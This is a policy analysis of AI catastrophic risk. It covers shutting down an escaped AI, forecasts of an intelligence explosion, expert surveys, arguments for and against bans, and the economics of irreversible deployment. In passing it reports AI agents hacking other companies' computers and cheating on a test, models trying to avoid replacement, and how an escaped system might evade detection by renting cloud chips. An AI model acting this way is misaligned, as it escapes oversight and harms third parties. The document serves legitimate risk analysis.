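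None of these is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a strongly worded summary of the study. Using a pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, so shutting all of it down would be nearly impossible, and trying to would ruin the economy. A tool AI that could pursue a rogue system through the world's computers would have to spread widely itself, and might be about as hard to recall. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

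His study is narrower than the phrase "no ultimate weapon" suggests. He chose only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. That excluded more local measures like those that ended the July incident, when one company cut off access and another stopped its tests. The study shows that a government should not count on a last-minute rescue, but it leaves open whether cloud companies and network operators in many countries could stop an escaped system by following a plan they had agreed in advance.

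Before governments could stop an escaped AI system, they would have to identify it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to establish who was behind the attack. In a real case, four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were involved, even though both companies were investigating and neither had a reason to deceive the other. A delay like that between rival governments could be dangerous, because an attack by a system that nobody controls may look very much like an attack by the country it came from.

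### Would the hardware give it away?

Optimists reply that a very dangerous system would be too big to hide. A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish the models' sizes, but a model with five trillion parameters, compressed to one byte each, would take up 5,000 gigabytes and need more than 60 such chips working together. Homes and ordinary offices do not have that many. The companies that do usually rent them out by the hour and would probably notice if 60 chips stopped earning money. Moving a file that large would also be easy to notice.

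This is a good reason to doubt that a leading model could survive for long on machines it had stolen, especially for the largest systems, which are presumably the most dangerous. It is less convincing if the system can pay for machines. Cloud companies routinely rent out clusters of this size, and they have little reason to look closely at a customer who has a plausible name and pays the bill. Owners can also be slow to notice misuse of their own equipment. A hacking campaign that nobody at OpenAI had ordered ran on the company's computers from 8 to 19 July.

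The hardware requirement is also falling. Qwen3.6-27B replicated more reliably than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has more than four times as many parameters. If that trend continues, a level of ability that takes 60 chips today may eventually fit on a few. The need for hardware therefore limits the danger only while the smallest model that could do catastrophic harm is too large to run unnoticed. No one has shown that a model small enough for a single chip could threaten humanity, so there is probably still a wide gap between the largest model that could run unnoticed and the smallest that could do catastrophic harm. Governments could help preserve this gap by requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are and by tracking where large clusters of chips are, but a copy running in a country that did neither would be much harder to find.

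## Is catastrophe within the next few years overstated?

### Serious harm, catastrophe and extinction

Warnings about AI often conflate three claims. The first is that AI will soon do serious but recoverable harm, such as fraud and cyberattacks. The second is that it will soon cause a catastrophe that kills millions. The third is that it could someday wipe out humanity, perhaps decades from now. A UK House of Lords committee distinguished between them. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated, but said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that early-warning indicators were lacking.

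The genie argument does not depend on catastrophe, or any serious harm, coming soon, because its first premise sets no date. Timing still matters because the conclusion is that governments should act now. If everyone knew that the danger was a century away, governments could wait. The argument therefore works only if there is a real chance that the point of no return will come before governments could gather decisive evidence and then make a treaty. That point could come years before any disaster, for instance on the day someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

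Showing that a catastrophe before 2030 is very unlikely weakens the case for hurry but does not refute the argument. Refuting it would require showing that AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe, or that the point of no return is far off. Supporters who predict disaster by a particular year claim more than they need to, and they will look foolish if it does not happen by then.

The claim that serious harm will come soon is the easiest of the three to defend, though experts disagree about what form the harm will take. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 types of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, while 23.5% picked the concentration of power. If the experts had chosen at random, each option would have been picked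 by about 12.5% of them.

### What insiders said in 2026

Many of the year's warnings came from people who build the systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He said he had come to this view reluctantly.

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They claimed that their employers were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would pose serious risks. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. But it concluded that people understand much less about how much automation would speed up AI development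 and what dangers would follow. It still favoured some preparation.

These are mainly forecasts about research, and one can accept them without expecting a catastrophe. Observers also disagree about them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some think full automation is on the way, while others see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

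### The intelligence explosion paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which appeared on 28 September 2026, is the most prominent statement of the case for concern. Its 22 authors include Clark, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. An intelligence explosion would occur if AI systems took over AI research and built better AI researchers, which would build better ones still, so that years of progress took months or less.

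Their evidence that the process may be starting comes largely from the companies. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The second figure deserves some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

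A company can copy an AI researcher, whereas a human researcher takes years to train. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese article by Dong Jing (董静), describes a paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton. The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Whether that would set off an intelligence explosion depends, according to the paper, on the return to research effort, or *r*.

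In a simple model of this kind, *r* is the number of times the AI researchers' speed doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before, but the researchers work 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as fast, so it takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. Historical data from three areas of AI research put *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and at 1.9 it takes 46% less. If *r* were 0.8, each would take 15% longer and there would be no explosion.

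AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, according to a calculation that assumes full automation and similar values of *r*. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

The calculation depends heavily on *r* staying above 1 after automation. In the past, chips and researchers increased together, but a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Olson (2026) reports in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* that the researchers behind the calculation accept this. They describe an explosion as far from certain and list shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that good ideas become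 harder to find as a field advances, and that one slow step can hold up a process however fast the other steps become.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration strictly, as a state in which AI systems are sufficient to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, although some writers have assumed that it does. Anthropic's figures do not establish it either, because AI was doing more of the work while the industry was also buying huge numbers of chips. They do not show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

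The earliest date in the paper is mid-2028, when AI could, according to some tentative extrapolations, automate research projects that take months. The paper presents extinction only as the extreme result of losing control of such systems. It therefore supports the claim that the time for making rules may be short, but it does not forecast catastrophe by 2030.

### Surveys and forecasts

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. It also surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of answering forecasting questions, mostly about politics and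 economics. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but the 2026 panel used a stricter definition, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Survey | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
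| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance of the same outcome through human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Year AGI arrives, if it arrives before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |

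None of these questions is about the next few years. If the AI experts' median 3% risk of extinction were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, it would come to about 0.2% in any five-year period. The risk is unlikely to be even, but even if a third of it fell before 2031, the chance of extinction by then would be only 1%. The claim that AI will probably kill everyone within five years puts the risk far above any of these medians.

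The answers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts got a higher median when it named a specific way for the disaster to happen, although one route cannot be more likely than all routes combined. This suggests many respondents do not have a settled number in mind. The 5% median is also oddly stable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the same figure from a survey published in 2018, long before ChatGPT. People may give this number when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

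According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey described this as a feedback loop that, once AI did most research, would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Its article does not present this result as a forecast of when such an explosion would begin.

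The 2026 panel gives the strongest support for near-term scepticism. Its experts put the chance that AGI will exist before 2100 at 80%, so their median of 2050 implies a chance of only about 40% by that year. But someone whose best guess is 2050 may still think there is a 10% chance by 2030, and the genie argument depends on those early years. The institute has also said that recent AI test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AGI forecasts are also an imperfect guide to catastrophe, since a malicious user might cause one before AGI exists, and AGI might arrive without causing one.

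### The route from capability to extinction

Critics often object that nobody has shown how a capable AI system would kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes. In one, people using AI cause mass death, by accident or on purpose, for example with a new pathogen. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival.

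The second route has five steps. Developers fail to specify what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The system adopts intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. It becomes far more capable than people. It resists their attempts to correct it, and they cannot regain control. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total probability of about 3%. The total depends heavily on these estimates, since it is 33% at 80% per step and 0.03% at 20%.

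Researchers have seen some of the earlier steps in a mild form, including models that tried to avoid being replaced, but nobody has seen the whole sequence. Supporters reply that by the time anyone had seen all of it, it would be too late to regulate. That is fair, but if they stopped there, no evidence could count against their argument. They need to say which intermediate findings would make them less worried. For instance, if successive generations of more capable models became easier to correct, supporters ought to lower their estimate of the risk.

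Other critics accept the steps but expect people to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

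Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could count on being able to intervene once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money in financial markets and manipulate the people guarding it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because they infer that a superintelligence would outwit people from their definition of it as greatly exceeding people at almost everything, and the critics doubt that any real system would have such powers. Pinker's advice concerns the time before anyone builds the system. If that is the best time to intervene, governments need a way to stop a company or country that decides to build one anyway. His objection is a good answer to fatalism, but it also gives supporters of early rules one of their best arguments.

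A related view is that the danger comes from human recklessness and malice, which governments should tackle anyway, so there is no need to study AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing these failings would help a great deal, but reply that people may need to study extreme scenarios to know which failings matter most.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested part of the misuse route in an experiment on whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Language models score well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also requires practical skill.

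The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

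Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each task. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

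The trial is good evidence that an AI model's high score on a biology test does not mean it can turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but much weaker evidence that AI gives beginners no help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also got only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image.

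In other respects the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified DNA assembly and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attacker would also have to choose a dangerous virus, obtain what they needed to make it and avoid detection.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes and may gain more from its help. The result is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had already put biological weapons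 within easy reach of amateurs, but it has no bearing on loss of control.

### Miotti and Kaplan on superintelligence

In the summer of 2026, the magazine *Persuasion* published an exchange in which a central question was whether an AI system could come to act against people. In June, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He wrote that engineers grow AI systems from data and do not understand their inner workings, so nobody knows how to keep control of one far more capable than people. He thought a ban enforceable because advanced AI depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres visible in satellite images. But he warned that as methods and chips improve, the resources needed may become too small to monitor within a few years.

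Miotti's deadline is the date when monitoring stops working. He can be right about that deadline even if a catastrophe is decades away, so his case is more robust than some of his language about companies racing towards a catastrophe.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied in July with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He supports regulation, including testing and approval of the most powerful systems, but rejects the case for a ban. He argues that intelligence is a collection of skills that nobody can put on a single scale, so it makes little sense to speak of machines surpassing it. He also thinks that self-improvement must run into limits. A browser might cut a page's loading time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second, but it can never deliver the page before the user asks for it. Finally, he argues that computers have no intentions beyond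 their instructions and that any departure from what the user meant is a bug.

The first of these points gives Kaplan little support. A system could be better than people at many separate skills, including hacking and persuasion, without anyone measuring its general intelligence. A limit on improvement also does not make the improvement safe. His imaginary browser becomes a hundred times faster before it reaches the limit, and an AI system that became a hundred times better at finding software flaws could do immense damage even if it then stopped improving.

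Kaplan's most important claim is about intentions. Writing the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, he took the agents' attempt to cheat on their test as proof that they were still doing an assigned task. He is right that the incident can be explained without an AI that "wakes up" and decides it dislikes people, but Miotti's argument doesn't depend on such an AI either. A system that pursues an assigned goal by breaking into other companies' computers is dangerous whether one calls its behaviour a goal or a bug. The two men disagree about how bad such a bug could be in a much more capable system, and whether developers would catch it first. Kaplan gives no reason to think that bugs become milder as systems become more powerful.

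Kaplan's argument is stronger when he turns to the benefits that a ban would give up. Road accidents kill over a million people a year, and he expects self-driving vehicles to prevent most of these deaths. AI could also help to develop vaccines against the viruses that people fear it will help to make. However, he also says that current systems, which are well short of superintelligence, are already transforming science. A ban that applied only to superintelligence would leave those systems in use. His objection therefore depends on his claim that nobody can draw a line between superintelligence and other AI, so that an effective ban would have to cover all leading models. If he is right, Miotti's proposal would lose far more of AI's benefits than Miotti suggests.

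### Can anyone put a number on it?

In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, so estimates rest on personal judgement.

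Forecasters can have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be badly wrong about very rare events. They often use the Brier score, which for a single question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Suppose two people forecast an event that does not happen. One gives it a 1% chance and scores 0.0001, while the other gives it a 0.01% chance and scores 0.00000001. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the difference in their scores is negligible.

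This is a strong objection to any policy that depends on a precise probability, such as a treaty judged worthwhile at 5% but not at 1%. It is less damaging to the genie argument, whose first premise doesn't include a probability. It also applies to optimists, because if nobody can justify 5%, nobody can justify one in a million, and a government that takes no precautions is acting as though the risk were very low. How governments should act on a low or unknown probability is a separate problem. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful whether or not the extreme risks are real, and some early rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would meet that standard.

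### How fast will people adopt advanced AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and other organisations then change how they work to use them. Every stage takes time, and the last is slow because people have to retrain, redesign their work and satisfy safety rules. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the new motors. If AI follows that pattern, governments will see many smaller failures before anyone gives AI enough power to cause a catastrophe.

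*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. It also rejects the idea that people can stay safe merely by controlling AI systems, without giving them suitable goals. The project forecasts rapid AI development and has publicly debated both men.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of catastrophe within a few years if the disaster requires AI to run factories, power stations or armies. It is less reassuring about a system that escapes from its developer or helps someone make a weapon, since neither depends on hospitals and banks adopting AI. AI companies can also use their own systems without waiting for customers. The rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic, if it is even roughly accurate, took five months. Slow adoption elsewhere could give governments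 a false sense of security if they judge progress by the AI they see in ordinary workplaces.

### Does the warning distract from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply. Critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In a 2024 blog post summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, Thorstad adds that companies and politicians can use a distant danger as an excuse for not dealing with existing ones.

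Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news items about existential threats from AI, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

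Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still thought were more likely. In the second experiment, the group that read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

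The study makes it hard to argue that a frightened public forgets about bias or job losses. But participants read five short items once and answered immediately, so the study cannot show the effect of years of news coverage. The critics are also concerned with more than public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten inspectors, for example, has to divide them between the two problems, even if ministers can worry about both at once.

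Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence that governments still act on AI's current harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current harms but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias and fraud. These examples are American and a few years old, and one of the group works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Still, critics who think attention has shifted away from current harms need to identify a law or budget that lost out, and these examples do little to support their case. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

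Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend focusing on nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for organisations with an interest in campaigning, but their advice suggests that supporters of early rules have practical reasons to take present harms seriously.

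### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sam Altman has called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he leads OpenAI, a company that is trying to build it. Critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful and therefore valuable. Kaplan suggests that alarm about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model was free publicity before a share sale. The *Nature* editorial argued more broadly that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race for AI and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate it.

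Companies can profit from regulation as well as from fear. A costly licence is a smaller burden for a large company than for a new competitor, and a ban on open weights would remove the free alternatives to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. They also mention a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from taking safety concerns to regulators. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have little reason to silence them. Many people who give the warning also have no AI products to sell. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely.

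A speaker's motive doesn't show whether a warning is true, but it affects how far to trust the speaker. An executive's prediction that AI will soon be enormously powerful deserves some skepticism because it also appeals to investors. There is less reason to doubt an executive who supports mandatory inspections or a power to halt their own research. The intelligence explosion paper calls for independent evaluators and ways to pause some AI work, which would restrict the companies that employ several of its authors. Even so, much of its evidence comes from figures that those companies chose to publish and that outsiders cannot yet check.

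## Does irreversibility justify acting before the evidence is in?

Even if the chance of catastrophe is low, or nobody can estimate it, governments may have a reason to hold back from an irreversible step. They may know more next year, and a mistake they can correct does less harm than one they cannot. Economists began to work out the value of waiting in the 1970s, usually for the irreversible decision to build on wild land.

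### Option value

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea into environmental economics. Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974) developed it with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner can postpone the road and still build it later, but cannot get the forests back once it is built.

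Analysts usually subtract the road's average cost from its average benefit and recommend building if the result is positive. This method ignores the planner's freedom to change course after learning more, so it favours building too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have made this mistake. A planner who decides now gets the higher of the two options' average payoffs. If the planner instead waits to learn the truth before deciding, they can choose the better option in each case, and the average of those payoffs is never lower. The difference between the two averages is the option value, which exists even for a planner who does not mind risk.

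As Fisher explains, waiting has value only if the planner will learn something new and hasn't already made a commitment that prevents them from acting on it.

Irreversibility alone does not settle whether to act before the evidence is in. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote them in *Quasi-Option Value* against a critic who, they say, had confused the option value of waiting, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be. The prospect of learning also does not always favour caution when the choice is how much to build rather than whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

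### A worked example

Suppose a company has built an AI system that could run for two periods. If the system is safe, it yields 10 in each period. With probability *p* it is dangerous, and deploying it causes a loss of 20 if the company can withdraw it afterwards and 200 if nobody can. If the company waits one period, it earns nothing in that period but learns whether the system is safe, and then deploys it only if it is.

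| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value | At *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, reversible | 20 | −20 | 20(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 20 − 40*p* | 16 |
| Deploy now, irreversible | 20 | −200 | 20(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 20 − 220*p* | −2 |
| Wait one period | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p* | 9 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% risk, the company should deploy the system if it can withdraw it later and wait if it can't. Waiting is better than irreversible deployment when 10 − 10*p* > 20 − 220*p*, which is when the risk *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the company can withdraw the system, waiting is better only when *p* is above 1/3.

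If people learn nothing by waiting, deploying later carries the same risk for half the benefit, so the choice is between deploying now and never deploying. Never deploying is better when 20 − 220*p* is below zero, meaning *p* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Between 4.8% and 9.1%, then, the case for delay depends entirely on what people will learn in the meantime, which requires someone to do the research.

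The example also shows that waiting can have an option value and still be the wrong choice. At a 3% risk, a company that waits and learns the truth has an expected payoff of 9.7, while one that waits, learns nothing and deploys anyway has an expected payoff of 3.7. The option value is the difference, 6. Deploying at once is still better than waiting, because its expected payoff is 13.4.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose they never fail a safe system but miss some dangerous ones, so a system that passes may still be dangerous. With one period left, deploying it is worthwhile only if the remaining risk is below 1/21. If the risk was 10% before testing, the tests must catch at least 55% of dangerous systems. Weaker tests are useless here, because deployment would not be worthwhile even if the system passed.

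These figures are invented, and the 4.8% threshold is close to the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey only by coincidence. A larger benefit or a smaller loss would change the threshold.

### Should AI spread slowly?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", after which it does more harm than good and some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The more capable the technology is, the greater the harm. Society learns from each year without a disaster that one is less likely to come.

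The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the potential damage is smallest and add others as confidence grows. As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, an average wait of 20 years if there is one, and a 50% chance that an affected sector is stuck with the technology. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Adoption is slow because evidence of safety builds slowly. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance of one from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%.

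If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster would do more damage in a disaster, and faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), states the condition more carefully, limiting the result to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

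Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems. Regulators who know too little to set such a tax could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

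The 40-year figure is not a recommendation, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The disasters they consider include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, after which the rest of the economy carries on. In their model, years without a disaster also count as evidence of safety. That evidence would be weaker if each year's systems were much more capable than the last, because safe experience with weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones.

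### What if people can learn only by using AI?

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the assumption that people learn about harms merely because time passes, a process he calls "lab learning". Some harms, such as misinformation and disruption to schools, may become clear only when people use AI widely. If so, delaying adoption postpones the discovery of those harms as well as the benefits. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work in Economic Policy, says the precautionary argument is then "turned on its head".

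In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period, from not at all (*x* = 0) to everywhere (*x* = 1). If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light is also *x*, so wider use teaches more. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight the planner gives to the second period. If adoption is reversible, immediate full adoption pays as long as

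*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0.

The first two terms give the expected payoff in the first period, and the last gives the benefit of continuing if no harm appears. The reversible case in the worked example corresponds to *b* = 10, *d* = 30 and *δ* = 1, since a dangerous system then produces a net loss of 20. A planner who could never learn whether the system is dangerous would adopt AI only if *μ* were below 1/3, while one who learns from use would adopt it up to 1/2, because the chance to learn can justify an expected loss in the first period.

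Gans compares what planners should do in the first period with what they would do if they could learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without further information, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
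| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

His reply is therefore narrower than the slogan about turning precaution on its head. When adoption is irreversible, an optimist should slow down regardless of how people learn about the harm. A pessimist should allow some use to learn more, but only if a good result could change the decision. Above all, the model assumes that a planner who discovers the harm survives to respond to it. Nobody could learn from human extinction, so people would have to learn about that risk from lesser incidents or experiments.

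Environmental economists had a similar dispute forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but a botanist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. They thought evidence should settle which kind of learning applied, and that research was often the more relevant kind.

For AI, the answer depends on the harm. Schools probably cannot find out how chatbots affect a generation of pupils without letting pupils use them. By contrast, Hong and colleagues' trial with novices and Air and colleagues' self-replication experiment tested dangerous abilities on a small scale, in settings the researchers had arranged. The Hugging Face incident falls between these cases because it took large numbers of agents running at once, but most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.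 Developers can therefore learn a good deal about the most dangerous abilities before release, although internal use carries its own risk.

### Staged release

A developer can test a system internally, offer it to selected partners, open it to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights last or not at all. OpenAI published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 during 2019. Gans recommends something similar in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he calls for small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them. In a longer extract in Business and Finance, he does not rule out a pause. He also mentions Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Governments eventually banned both, but only after the lead had poisoned people and Freon had damaged the ozone layer, so learning by use can be slow and harmful.

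His model helps explain the appeal of a middle course. When adoption is irreversible, the payoff from learning is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of people using AI. This payoff is zero if nobody uses AI, because nobody learns anything, and zero if everyone does, because there is nothing left to protect. It is greatest when half of people use it.

In the worked example, suppose the company first releases the system at a tenth of full scale, and this trial reveals whether the system is dangerous. If it is safe, the company earns 1 from the trial and then 10 from the full release. With a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, the value of the trial depends on what happens in that case.

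| If the system is dangerous | Loss | Expected value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw it, and harm grows with use | 2 | 9.7 |
| Nobody can withdraw it, but harm grows with use | 20 | 7.9 |
| A single copy can do all the damage | 200 | −10.1 |

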